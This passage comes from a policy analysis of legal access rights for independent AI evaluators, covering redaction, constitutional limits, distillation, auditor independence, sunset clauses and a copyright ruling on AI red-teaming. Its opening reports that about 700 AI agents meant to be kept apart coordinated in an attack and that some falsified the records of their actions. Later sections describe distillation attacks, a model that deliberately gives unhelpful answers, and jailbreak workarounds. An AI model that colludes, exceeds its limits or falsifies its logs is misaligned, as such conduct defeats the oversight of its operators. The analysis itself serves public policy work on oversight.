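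About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, which the investigators could not query. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either, so a right to the same access as employees would not have helped. A duty to preserve any model involved in a serious incident might have. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had asked for outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse training data.

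Even with these limits, Wijk and colleagues were able to report that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart had communicated with one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Some had falsified parts of the record of their actions. OpenAI's own report covered the whole two-month incident, but in less depth.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report, apart from a general description of its scope and terms. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI removed some details of how the research model was trained and used. Those details could matter to anyone trying to judge whether the behaviour will recur. The investigators stated that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the report noted it.

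The evaluators also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI. They stood by their findings but acknowledged that their decisions were influenced by the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Redaction rules cannot prevent this kind of caution, but a legal right of access would reduce it.

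The law gave the investigators little bargaining power. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* notes that California's S.B. 53 did not even require OpenAI to report the incident, because the act defines a reportable incident too narrowly.

### Who decides what the public can read

In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said evaluators should have "editorial independence". But as recently as October 5, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. The companies worried that evaluators could carry secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators stationed at one company from working at another at the same time.

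Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it has worked with before control their methods, conclusions and what they publish. With new firms, it reserves the right to comment on reports and approve them, which gives the least freedom to the evaluators with the least bargaining power. OpenAI said it did not want approval over the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

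The summer pilot at OpenAI had stricter terms. The company received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions. The evaluators expected more openness in future.

Practice has varied considerably between agreements. In October 2025, METR (2025) disclosed that it had reviewed OpenAI's safety tests for the open model gpt-oss under a confidentiality agreement that required the company to approve its post. A few months later, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and stated that no undisclosed redaction was important to its conclusions. Readers can learn from such a statement whether the evaluator thinks the omissions matter, though not what was omitted.

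The FRONTIER Act, the July bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would replace some of this bargaining with rules. In the public version of a licensed verifier's report, a developer could remove material only as far as reasonably necessary to protect:

- trade secrets
- cybersecurity
- its mechanisms for preventing risk
- public safety
- national security
- personal privacy.

The public version would have to describe the type of material removed and justify its removal. The Under Secretary, the US Attorney General or a participating state attorney general could request a review of any redaction they thought was too broad. The Under Secretary would have 30 days to decide and could read the full report in private.

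| | What the company can remove | Can readers learn of a removal? | Who can have it reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face investigation | Any non-public information, except the general scope and terms | Yes, from the evaluators' statement | No outside review |
| OpenAI's summer pilot | Sensitive information, from a summary only | Evaluators could not disclose it independently | No outside review |
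| FRONTIER Act, verifier's report | Material that falls under the six grounds | Yes, with a reason | Certain federal and state officials |

The bill would be a clear improvement, but the ground for removing information about "risk-prevention mechanisms" is too broad. If a verifier found that a filter meant to block help with nerve agents fails one time in five, the developer could argue that the failure rate is information about such a mechanism and should be removed, though it is the finding the public most needs. Congress could let developers hide how to defeat a safeguard but require them to publish the verifier's conclusion about how well it works.

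The review procedure also leaves out the people most likely to notice a bad redaction. A verifier knows exactly what the developer removed but cannot ask for a review, and neither can academics or journalists. The bill also exempts verifiers' reports and supporting materials from freedom of information requests. The yearly compliance audits have similar redaction rules but no procedure for disputes.

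A right to publish also has to override private contracts. According to Reuters, one contract bars evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Congress could void any term that restricts publication more than the statute does. In 2016 it voided terms in standard contracts that stopped customers from posting honest reviews.

### Takings and trade secrets

An American access law must also satisfy the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that this protection can cover trade secrets. Monsanto had submitted safety data to the Environmental Protection Agency to register its pesticides, and objected to the agency's power to disclose the data and use it when judging competitors' applications.

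The result depended on the law in force when Monsanto submitted the data. Between 1972 and 1978, the law guaranteed confidentiality for trade secrets, so breaching that guarantee could be a taking. From 1978, the law specified how the agency could use and disclose the data. Monsanto submitted data under those terms in return for the right to sell its products, so there was no taking of that later data.

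Developers' best answer is that they need no such permission to sell an AI model. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court refused to treat the right to sell raisins as a special benefit that the government could grant in exchange for part of a farmer's crop. Developers could also cite *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), in which the Court found that California had taken property by letting union organisers onto farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. An evaluator stationed permanently in a company's offices would be there far longer.

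Supporters of access laws reply that confidential access leaves a trade secret intact. *Monsanto* concerned disclosure and use for competitors' benefit, while an evaluator who must keep the weights secret deprives the developer of neither the model nor its commercial value. As for physical entry, the Court said in *Cedar Point* itself that health and safety inspections would generally not be takings when the government makes them a condition of a licence, permit or registration.

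The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to file a yearly disclosure statement before developing or operating a frontier model, and this filing might serve as that registration. The government's case would be stronger if the law made researcher access an express condition of registering, though a court could still ask whether registration gives developers any real benefit. If the government lost, the court would usually order compensation rather than block the law.

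Under *Monsanto*, a broad promise of secrecy could require the government to compensate developers for later disclosure, so a statute should state from the start which findings evaluators will publish.

### Inspections without a warrant

The Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made hotels show their guest registers to the police on demand. An owner who refused could be arrested on the spot. The Court held that the owner must first have a chance to take the objection to a neutral decision-maker.

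Inspectors need less approval in a few closely regulated industries, but the Court listed only four: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and vehicle scrapyards. It declined to add hotels, so a government would have difficulty adding AI, which has been regulated far less. A developer could therefore challenge a law that let officials enter its offices or demand its weights without notice. It might bring the same challenge to an inspection by a private verifier if the law compelled the inspection and required the results to go to the government.

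The best reply is to write a quick hearing into the law. A developer that objected to giving access could go before an independent judge, who would have to rule within, say, five working days. The developer would have to preserve the model and its logs until then, and penalties for refusal would begin only after the ruling. The FRONTIER Act's access clauses provide no such hearing, although its penalties can grow by $1 million a day. Collecting them would require a lawsuit, but a developer would have to risk the penalties to get its objection heard. The hearing would delay evaluators by a week at most and remove the strongest argument based on *Patel*.

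### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak. Following *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), courts are more willing to let the government make a company disclose plain facts about its product than express an opinion. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that California probably could not require online businesses to write reports on how their services might harm children. A developer could make much the same argument against a law that required it to say whether it thinks its model might cause a catastrophe.

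That argument is strong against compulsory risk reports but much weaker against access, because giving an evaluator access to a model is conduct, and the evaluator writes the opinion. In *Rumsfeld v. Forum for Academic and Institutional Rights* (2006), the Court upheld a law that withheld federal money from universities whose law schools did not give military recruiters the same access as other employers. It reasoned that the law regulated the schools' conduct rather than their speech.

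The FRONTIER Act is weaker on publication, because it would make a developer post a summary of a verifier's findings on its own website, including findings the developer disputes. Congress could avoid most of this problem by having the Under Secretary publish the summary and letting the developer add a response.

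## Effects on competition

Researchers with deep access to a model can learn things that are commercially valuable to rival developers. Requiring access also costs developers money, which large companies can afford more easily than small ones. Developers must buy audits that few organisations can yet provide, and the auditors depend on those developers for income.

### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. Companies often do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. DistilBERT, released in 2019, was 40% smaller than Google's BERT but kept 97% of its performance, according to Techzine's *Distillation is a major issue for AI labs* (2026). In October 2024, OpenAI gave developers instructions for distilling its leading models through its API.

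A student learns more from each example if its developer can see the teacher's token probabilities. Training then adjusts the student's weights to reduce

loss = −Σ p_teacher(k) × log p_student(k)

where the sum covers every possible next token k. The loss is lowest when the student gives each token the same probability as the teacher does. A developer with only the teacher's text has to treat each chosen token as if its probability had been 1, which throws away what the teacher "knew" about the alternatives. Charnock and colleagues include token probabilities in their middle access level, AL2, so that level would help a copier as well as an evaluator.

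A model's written reasoning is also valuable because it can contain information that the final answer leaves out, as OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* explains. The leading companies no longer show customers all of it, but companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice promise to show it to independent evaluators.

Developers have some evidence that rivals trying to copy their models would abuse research access. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It listed educational accounts and security research programmes among the routes most often used to set up such accounts.

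An access law would probably add little to the risk of models being copied if it gave researchers only what customers already get. Copiers can open ordinary accounts, and they also buy logs of other people's conversations, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). Approved researchers have to give a name, an institution and a research plan, which makes copying harder to hide. The risk is greater when researchers can see probabilities or reasoning that customers cannot.

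### Limits on researchers

A law can restrict who gets access to a model, how many queries they send and what they do with the answers. Each restriction makes the model harder to copy but can also stop useful research.

An eligibility rule could reasonably exclude people who train competing models, but a ban on all ties to the industry would exclude many of the researchers who know most about frontier models. For example, a professor whose laboratory once accepted free credits from Google would be excluded, though she is unlikely to copy Claude for Google. The law could exclude people who are currently helping to build a rival model and require everyone else to disclose their funding.

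Query limits work best against large copying campaigns. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, which would have needed at least 65 approved projects under a limit of 200,000 queries per project. But Anthropic attributed only about 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, few enough for a single project. A lower limit would catch more copiers but also more researchers. Ristea and Mavroudis, for example, collected 69,600 observations just to find out whether OpenAI's model names were stable. Since no single limit separates the two groups, reaching it should trigger a quick check of the project instead of ending it.

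A purpose limit would forbid researchers from using a model's answers to build a competing model. The wording matters because researchers often train small models on large models' answers, a practice called distillation. Goyal, Cen and Ho trained their lie detectors this way, and a ban on all training would have covered their work. Researchers also need to study distillation itself. OpenAI has studied internally how much more hacking ability a student model gains when it learns from the teacher model's exact reasoning rather than only from the output users normally see. An outside team could check that result only by training its own student. The law could allow this if the team kept the student in a secure environment and deleted it afterwards.

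Developers' own defences can also interfere with research. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), its new safeguards have cut the data that distillers collect by around 90% to 99%. Anthropic puts the false-alarm rate below 0.1%, but since September 24 it has charged for some blocked requests even when they are legitimate, according to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*. The false-alarm rate may be higher for researchers who study reasoning, since they send the kind of requests that the filters look for.

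Some defences against distillation are harder for researchers to notice than a blocked request. Techzine reports that Fable 5 responds to apparent distillation by hiding how it reached an answer and giving deliberately unhelpful answers. A researcher who triggered this defence by accident could conclude that the model was less capable or more evasive than it is. An access law should require developers to switch off such defences for approved projects, or at least to tell researchers when one has changed an answer.

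### Terms against competing models

Developers also use their contracts to stop copying. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) checked the terms of nine companies that sell access to models through an API. Six restricted benchmarking (running standard tests to compare models) or had broader terms that could cover it. Cohere explicitly prohibits benchmarking. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI instead restrict use of their services for competing products.

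A contract term against developing competing products makes sense when a rival collects millions of a model's answers to train its own chatbot. But if a university team releases a small open model for classifying medical questions and compares it with GPT-6.2, OpenAI could argue that the team is developing a competing product. OpenAI might never do so, but the team can't be sure of that before publishing.

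Abraham and Bucknall point to one case where a company enforced such a term. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's API access in July 2025, and benchmarking was reportedly among its concerns. OpenAI was an obvious competitor, so the case is weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat a university. But it shows that these terms can stop people from testing a model as well as from copying it.

*Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) reports that terms also tend to get stricter over time, and that some companies' terms block academic tests of AI in sensitive uses such as job interviews and police interviews. It proposes a standard "Research Use" addendum that would permit genuine research with ethical oversight. Abraham and Bucknall suggest a safe harbour for good-faith benchmarking, perhaps limited to people who have no commercial purpose and notify the provider. Excluding commercial purposes could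 shut out evaluation companies, which publish some of the most useful comparisons. A better condition would be that testers do not use the answers to train a rival product.

Research access differs from access for competitors in general because researchers want findings they can publish, while competitors want capabilities they can sell. Employees of rival developers can do good safety research too, but they don't need a statutory right to access because their companies can negotiate it with each other.

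### Size thresholds and the cost of compliance

Critics of regulation often argue that it protects large firms, which can afford lawyers and auditors that their smaller rivals can't. Current American measures exempt smaller developers to avoid this. The table compares the Illinois audit law with the July version of the FRONTIER Act in the U.S. House of Representatives. All three duties apply only above the training threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

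| Duty | Revenue | AI spending |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois yearly audit | $500 million or more in a year | No test |
| FRONTIER Act yearly audit | More than $50 million over three years | At least $1 billion over three years |
| FRONTIER Act licensed verifier | More than $5 billion over three years | At least $10 billion over three years |

The two audit rules would treat a start-up that has raised a lot of money but sells little differently. If it spent $1.2 billion on AI over three years and earned $90 million, it would need an auditor under the federal bill but not in Illinois. The federal test matches the risk more closely, since a model can be dangerous before it is profitable. But it also covers companies that rely on investors' money to pay for the audit.

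There seems to be no published estimate of what an access duty would cost a frontier developer, but a hypothetical figure can show how the burden would vary with company size. If a yearly audit cost $10 million, it would take up 3% of annual AI spending at the smallest company the bill requires to be audited, which spends about $333 million a year, and 0.3% at the smallest company in the top group.

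Financial audits also cost small companies more relative to their size. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2006 that, under new accounting rules, small public companies paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees per $100 of revenue, while the largest paid $0.13. Access laws would therefore probably burden smaller developers more relative to their size, though a charge of 3% is unlikely to keep a company out of a business where computing costs so much more.

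*Frontier AI Auditing* warns that small start-ups unable to undergo even a basic audit might decide not to launch a product. This is a good argument for exemptions, which these measures already contain. It would be a stronger objection to a law that covered every model above a computing threshold regardless of the company's size.

Others argue that duties confined to the largest firms help smaller ones. A developer just below the top threshold would not have to pay for a verifier or answer its recommendations within 14 days. It could also read its larger rivals' published reports and avoid their mistakes. But customers such as banks may come to prefer models that a licensed verifier has examined, which would give the largest companies some benefit from the duty.

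Both OpenAI and Anthropic backed the Illinois law. They may expect it to burden their rivals, or they may have found a yearly check of their own promises easy to comply with. Their support is weak evidence for either explanation. The companies disagree about the stricter Massachusetts proposal, which suggests that large developers do not share a single commercial interest in regulation.

A duty to serve independent researchers would have a different cost, because every approved project uses computing power. A fixed allowance for each project would burden a small developer more than a large one. The law could instead require each developer to set aside a percentage of its computing power or revenue, so that the duty grew with the company.

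### Lessons from competition law

Competition law sometimes forces a company to deal with its rivals, so it might seem to give researchers access without a new statute. In the United States, the essential-facilities doctrine requires a monopolist to share something that competitors need. In *MCI v. AT&T* (1983), an appeals court said that the claimant must show that a monopolist controls the facility, that a competitor cannot reasonably duplicate it, that the monopolist has refused to let the competitor use it, and that sharing it is feasible.

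Researchers would struggle to meet this test because they are not competitors, and because it would be hard to show that one company has a monopoly when several sell frontier models. A researcher who wants to know whether Claude deceives its users can't find out by testing Gemini, but the main question in competition law is whether customers have an alternative. The doctrine itself is also weak. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court noted that it had never recognised the doctrine and doubted that courts could set the price and terms of forced sharing.

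The EU goes further, but its duties also serve businesses. Under Article 6(7) of the Digital Markets Act, the largest platforms must let other companies' products, such as headphones or rival assistants, work with their operating systems and virtual assistants. A university that only wants to study an assistant has no product to connect, and the duty would not give it the model's activations.

These rules are more useful as examples of how to write an access duty. Price is easy to overlook. The European Commission ordered Microsoft in 2004 to give rivals the technical information their servers needed to work with Windows, and in 2008 it fined the company €899 million for charging too much for that information. A law that granted researchers access without mentioning price could lead to the same dispute. To avoid this, the law could make a basic allowance free and cap the charge for further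 use at the developer's cost.

Like Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, the Digital Markets Act limits the reasons a platform can give for refusing a request. A platform may protect the integrity of its system, but only through measures that are strictly necessary, proportionate and justified. Under a similar rule, an AI developer could refuse a request that endangered its weights, but would have to explain why a secure environment would not remove the danger.

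In Article 6(7), non-discrimination clearly means that outside companies get the same features that the platform's own products use. A rule for researchers also needs to require developers to treat critics as well as they treat friendly laboratories. Publishing every refusal with its reason would make favouritism easier to spot.

### Auditors who depend on the firms they review

An auditor who finds too many faults may lose the client. Credit-rating agencies faced this risk before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate packages of loans and could go to another agency if they disliked one agency's view. Scholl points out in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that the government had certified these agencies. The penalties came about a decade later and were never large enough to threaten them, while an agency that refused to give banks the ratings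 they wanted would have lost business immediately.

Scholl expects AI verifiers to compete on speed and cost in the same way. The FRONTIER Act relies mainly on the threat of losing a licence, which may do little to deter verifiers because catastrophes are so rare. Section 5 does not limit how often a developer may change verifiers, though the regulator's rules might.

Lawmakers and experts have suggested several remedies:

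| Remedy | Where it appears | What it would improve | What it would leave unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | FRONTIER Act verifiers | The regulator can exclude incompetent firms | The developer still chooses and pays |
| Ban on financial interests and payment by result | Illinois and FRONTIER Act audits | The auditor has no direct stake in the result | The auditor still wants next year's contract |
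| Assignment by a regulator | Pollution audits in India | The developer cannot shop for an easy auditor | The regulator needs enough auditors to choose from |
| Pooled or public funding | An option under the Massachusetts proposal | The developer cannot cut off the auditor's pay | The developer may still choose the auditor |
| Yearly report on the market | FRONTIER Act | Congress learns about shortages and conflicts | Nobody has to act on the report |

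Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan published some of the best evidence in 2013, from an experiment in Gujarat, India. For one group of factories, auditors were assigned at random, received a fixed fee from a central pool and knew that someone might repeat their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely than ordinary auditors to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much assignment alone helped. Measuring smoke again is also much easier than repeating a judgment about catastrophic risk.

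The FRONTIER Act includes part of this design, since the regulator could order a further assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings. That assessment would be most useful if a different verifier did it. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a separate body to inspect auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of American public companies. It also suggests that insurers could pay for audits, since they lose money if they misjudge a risk. That would work better for ordinary accidents than for a disaster too large for any insurer to cover.

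A ban on financial interests also needs to define the term clearly. METR relies on donations, but AI companies give it model access and tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. If free tokens counted as a financial interest, the ban could disqualify one of the most experienced evaluators. If they didn't, a developer could use them to support a friendly auditor. The simplest answer is to exempt only the tokens that an auditor needs for the audit itself.

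People question evaluators' independence for reasons other than money. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and has long worried about AI. Disclosing such ties would help readers judge them, but excluding people for their opinions would shrink an already small profession.

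### A small market for verifiers

In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* estimated that only a few hundred people worldwide worked full-time on outside safety evaluations of frontier AI. METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research 15 to 20. The UK's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff, but it is a public body that American developers couldn't simply hire.

Large accounting and consulting firms could add staff quickly, but more staff would not be enough. James and Chase Malackowski, who co-founded an AI assurance company, argue in The Korea Times that accounting firms know how to check a company against written rules but still have to add AI expertise to that work. They say evaluation laboratories know how to test models but don't normally certify compliance. The Malackowskis would stand to gain business from a new auditing profession, but their description fits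 the Illinois law, which requires both kinds of skill.

Irwin (2026) says in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* that there are not enough qualified people for a regime as demanding as the Massachusetts proposal. As a rough estimate, if five developers each needed three evaluations a year, and each evaluation took ten people 20 working days, the work would take 3,000 person-days, or about 14 full-time staff. With a separate team for each of four risks, the total would be about 55 staff. A profession of a few hundred could supply that many, but most of its members already have other work, and cybersecurity experts can't fill a shortage of biologists.

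Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team. That seems excessive for checking whether a company ran the tests it promised, but reasonable for a full safety review.

Some tests are also expensive. One tester said that to measure whether a model can exploit unknown security flaws, his team would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid (Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026)). Information about 20 flaws would therefore cost $1 million to $2 million, not including the cost of running the model.

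With so few evaluators, rival developers may have to share one. The ban on working for two developers at once, which Anthropic and OpenAI have discussed, would protect secrets but worsen the shortage. Strict confidentiality rules and separate teams would reduce capacity less. Sharing an auditor can also raise a competition problem if developers agree to pause work whenever a model fails the auditor's tests, because rivals normally may not agree to limit output. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) suggests that an independent auditor and objective tests would strengthen the case for letting a court weigh the benefits of such an agreement. A statute that required the audit and set the consequences of failing it would largely avoid this problem.

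The GAO's yearly report under the FRONTIER Act would also cover barriers to entry and the verifiers' independence from the industry. The first report would be due within a year of enactment, possibly before any verifier had finished an assessment. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends public reports at least every quarter, which would be more useful than yearly ones while the market is growing. Representative Sara Jacobs told Irwin that she and Don Beyer were working on a bill to have the government do some of the verification until there were enough private organisations to do it.

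A shortage of auditors and verifiers could also protect large developers from competition, and the size thresholds would not prevent this. After the first year, a company that grew into either of the FRONTIER Act's audited groups could have as little as 90 days to hire an auditor or verifier, while its established rivals might already have contracts with the best ones. If it could not hire one in time, it could face the bill's daily penalties. Congress could let the regulator extend the deadline for a company that had looked for an auditor and found none available, and have government evaluators examine its models in the meantime.

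## What happened to earlier laws with expiry dates or review duties

Lawmakers who require access to AI models do not yet know what the requirement will cost, whether there will be enough auditors to carry it out, or how long its definitions will fit the technology. Legislatures facing similar uncertainty have often given a law an end date or required a review. No law requiring access to frontier models has yet reached an expiry date, so any forecast has to rely on older laws about other subjects.

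### Two reasons for making a law temporary

Colonial legislatures and the early US Congress often passed temporary laws, as the legal scholar Jacob Gersen pointed out in 2007. He argued that such laws appeal partly because legislators who know little about a problem can watch what happens and decide again with better evidence. In his account, temporary laws also shift power. Supporters have to win a majority to keep the law, instead of opponents having to win one to repeal it. The legislature also gains leverage over the executive, which has to ask for renewal of any power it wants to keep.

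In *Constitutional Sunsets and Experimental Legislation* (2014), Sofia Ranchordás distinguishes sunset clauses from experimental laws, which try out a rule on a limited group or area for a limited time. She thinks both can help lawmakers keep up with fast-changing technology, provided that someone evaluates the rules before they end.

If temporary laws work mainly by producing information, we would expect renewals to follow the evidence, but if they work mainly by shifting power, what happens to a law should depend on who needs something from whom at the deadline. *An Experimental Test of Sunset Clauses* (Underhill and Ayres, 2022) cites earlier research suggesting that bills with sunset clauses are more likely to pass. A legislator might therefore accept an end date, even if the reason for it is weak, to get an access duty passed.

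### State agencies with an end date

Colorado passed the first modern state sunset law in 1976, and 36 states had one by 1982 (Kearney 1990, *Sunset*). These laws mostly set end dates for agencies and boards rather than for individual rules. Legislators hoped to abolish bodies that had outlived their purpose, such as a licensing board that mainly kept newcomers out of a trade.

Texas still has a demanding review process. A commission studies an agency, holds public hearings and recommends whether to keep, reform or abolish it. If lawmakers then do nothing, the agency ends automatically. The commission reviewed 13 state bodies in 2024 and 2025, and the legislature adopted a substantial share of its recommendations, according to the Knee Regulatory Research Center's *There Goes the Sun* (2026).

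Common Cause, an advocacy group that supported sunset laws, counted 271 boards and agencies that states had abolished by 1982. By January 1989 the total had risen only to 325, or about nine for each state that had adopted a sunset law. States abolished more than four-fifths of them in the first six years, perhaps because the early reviews removed the bodies with the fewest defenders. Kearney considered the many changes to surviving agencies more important than the abolitions.

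Opinions differ on whether the reviews were worth the money. March (1982), in *Colorado's Sunset Review 1976‐1981*, describes a process of trial and error that eventually became cost-effective. Alabama's legislature took on more reviews than it could do properly. South Carolina ended its programme in 1998 after finding that the reviews cost far more than the state gained by eliminating programmes, according to the Center for Effective Government's *Sunset Commissions* (2006). That comparison leaves out any benefit from improvements at the agencies that survived. In a Common Cause survey kept in the Alaska Legislature's committee files, two-thirds of respondents from states with sunset laws named efficiency and accountability as main benefits. The survey also found that legislators in at least one-sixth of the states that conducted reviews could document savings.

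Of the 45 states that answered a 2001 survey, 32 had at some point adopted a sunset review process, and half of those had since given it up. Other states kept the reviews but ended automatic expiry. The Book of the States' *Summary of Sunset Legislation* describes one state that did this in 1992, so its legislature now has to pass a bill to abolish an agency.

Newer research finds that the effect of a sunset provision depends on its design. Sobel and Dove (2016) compared the 50 states in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of State Regulatory Review* and found sunset provisions the most effective way to lower the overall level of regulation. Supporters of deregulation would count that as success, but if an access duty were among the regulations removed, researchers would lose access. Quandt warns in *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* that end dates become "symbolic deadlines" without credible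 and intensive review.

The reviews are also a bargaining tool. *Sunset Legislation in the States* (Baugus and Bose, 2015) argues that legislatures use them to limit the executive's influence over agencies. This makes sense in the 46 states whose legislatures sit only part-time and have few other ways to match a governor's influence.

Politicians can also use an expiry date as leverage against each other in unrelated disputes. In 2017, Texas's lieutenant governor, Dan Patrick, held back a routine bill to keep the state's medical board in existence, although hardly anyone thought Texas should stop licensing doctors. He wanted to force a special session on property taxes and on which public bathrooms transgender people could use. Lawmakers renewed the board in that session.

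State agencies are only loosely comparable to an access duty, because they have staff and budgets and can argue for their own survival. *Agency Heads' Assessments of Sunset Review in Texas, USA* (1997) suggests that agencies with more influence and constituency support can easily resist change. On that evidence, an expiry clause would threaten some access rights more than others. Licensed verifiers would have an income to defend and could hire lobbyists, while doctoral students who use a research API would probably lack the money and time to lobby.

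### Copyright exemptions that last three years

The closest precedent for a temporary right of access is Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 law that bans bypassing digital locks on copyrighted works, including software. Researchers looking for flaws in a car's software, for example, may have to break a lock to read it. The ban and a few narrow exceptions in the statute are permanent. The Librarian of Congress can add exemptions, but each lasts only three years.

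A round begins when the US Copyright Office invites petitions. Supporters of an exemption submit evidence, opponents answer it, supporters reply, and the Office holds hearings. The Register of Copyrights, who heads the Office, consults NTIA and then makes a recommendation to the Librarian. The last complete round took about 16 months, from June 2023 to October 2024, and set the exemptions for the next 36 months.

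The standard of proof is strict. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the record must show four things:

- The exemption would cover at least some works that copyright protects.
- The use people want to make of them is likely to be legal under copyright law.
- The ban on breaking locks causes the problem, rather than something else.
- The ban is more likely than not to harm users over the next three years.

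If the evidence is evenly balanced, the exemption fails. Individual cases and mere inconvenience are not enough. The Register also weighs five factors, including the effect on research and on the market for the works.

Despite this standard, the list has grown from two exemptions in 2000 to more than two dozen in 2024. Security research shows how uneven the growth was:

| Round | Exemption for security research |
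|---|---|
| 2006 | CDs whose copy protection created security flaws, after Sony BMG sold discs that secretly installed such software |
| 2010 | Video games on personal computers |
| 2012 | None |
| 2015 | Consumer devices, cars and some medical devices, mostly after a one-year delay |
| 2018 | Most software, without the earlier list of devices |
| 2021 | No longer conditional on the research breaking no other law |
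| 2024 | Renewed |

Someone who began testing games in 2011 could have lost the exemption a year later, and a university could hardly plan a long programme around it. But the three-year cycle also gave researchers repeated chances to show that earlier limits were too tight, and the Office removed several of those limits. If Congress had made the 2006 exemption permanent with no way to broaden it, researchers might still be allowed to examine only CDs.

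Expiry can also undo a popular rule. In 2012 the Librarian of Congress declined to renew an exemption that let people unlock newly bought mobile phones for use on another network. More than 100,000 people signed a petition to the White House, and Congress restored the exemption in August 2014. Researchers who study AI models are too few to get a law passed within two years, as phone owners did.

### Simpler renewal from 2018

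Until 2018, supporters had to prove the need for each exemption again in every round. The Office then added a faster procedure for renewing existing exemptions. A petitioner confirms that the need continues, and the Office recommends renewal unless opponents show a relevant change in the law or the facts. The Association of Research Libraries still calls the process burdensome, lengthy and at times adversarial.

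This largely reversed the burden of proof for renewals. In the 2024 round, opponents filed six comments against four exemptions, and none succeeded. The Register recommended renewing 25 of the 26 exemptions from the previous round. The 26th let players with physical disabilities bypass video game locks to use alternative controllers. Nobody petitioned to renew it, so the Register did not recommend it, although the Office had not found that players no longer needed it.

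The U.S. Copyright Office, which reviews exemptions every three years, has urged Congress to make some of them permanent, including those for people with disabilities. Its recommendation is some evidence in favor of permanent rules in those areas, because an agency that runs a review has good reason to consider it useful.

### The refusal of an exemption for AI research in 2024

In the same round, a petitioner asked for an exemption to study bias in generative AI models. Other supporters wanted it to cover a wider field they called trustworthiness research, including tests for discrimination and harmful outputs. These supporters included a group of academics and the Hacking Policy Council, which campaigns for legal protection of security researchers.

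The supporters listed three kinds of barrier on AI services: accounts, limits on the rate of requests, and safeguards that stop a model from giving certain answers. The Register concluded that the ways researchers described of getting past them were unlikely to break Section 1201:

- A banned researcher who opens a new account is using a valid password, and most district courts have held that this does not count as breaking a lock, even without permission.
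- A researcher who waits between requests is complying with a rate limit, and OpenAI's own documentation explains how to do it.
- A jailbreak prompt reaches the model in the same way as any other prompt, so it does not disable the safeguard as a technical lock.

The supporters also had trouble showing that Section 1201 was what hindered the research. AI companies run their models on their own servers and can close any account, whether or not copyright law permits the research. The supporters cited a study of jailbreaks in which researchers tested Baidu's chatbot Ernie only briefly because of rate limits and the risk of suspension. The Register found no sign that fear of Section 1201 had held them back. The artist whom Midjourney repeatedly banned had opened more accounts and finished the project. The supporters said that the law discouraged research in general, but they named no project that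 anyone had abandoned because of it.

NTIA disagreed on one point. It thought that a researcher who used a jailbreak to extract a model's hidden instructions could be breaking a digital lock, and it accepted academics' statements that the law deterred them. It also asked the Register to read the existing security exemption as covering some AI research. She declined, partly because that exemption requires either a lawfully acquired device or the system owner's authorisation, and people who test a model on a company's servers against its wishes have neither.

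The Register called the research valuable and probably lawful, but worried that an unnecessary exemption could do harm by implying that research outside it was illegal. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024) records that the Librarian adopted her recommendations in full. In *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law welcomed the reasoning because the Office had said that common testing methods do not violate Section 1201 on their own. A researcher can cite that view in court, but a judge does not have to follow it, and it does not stop a company from closing the researcher's account.

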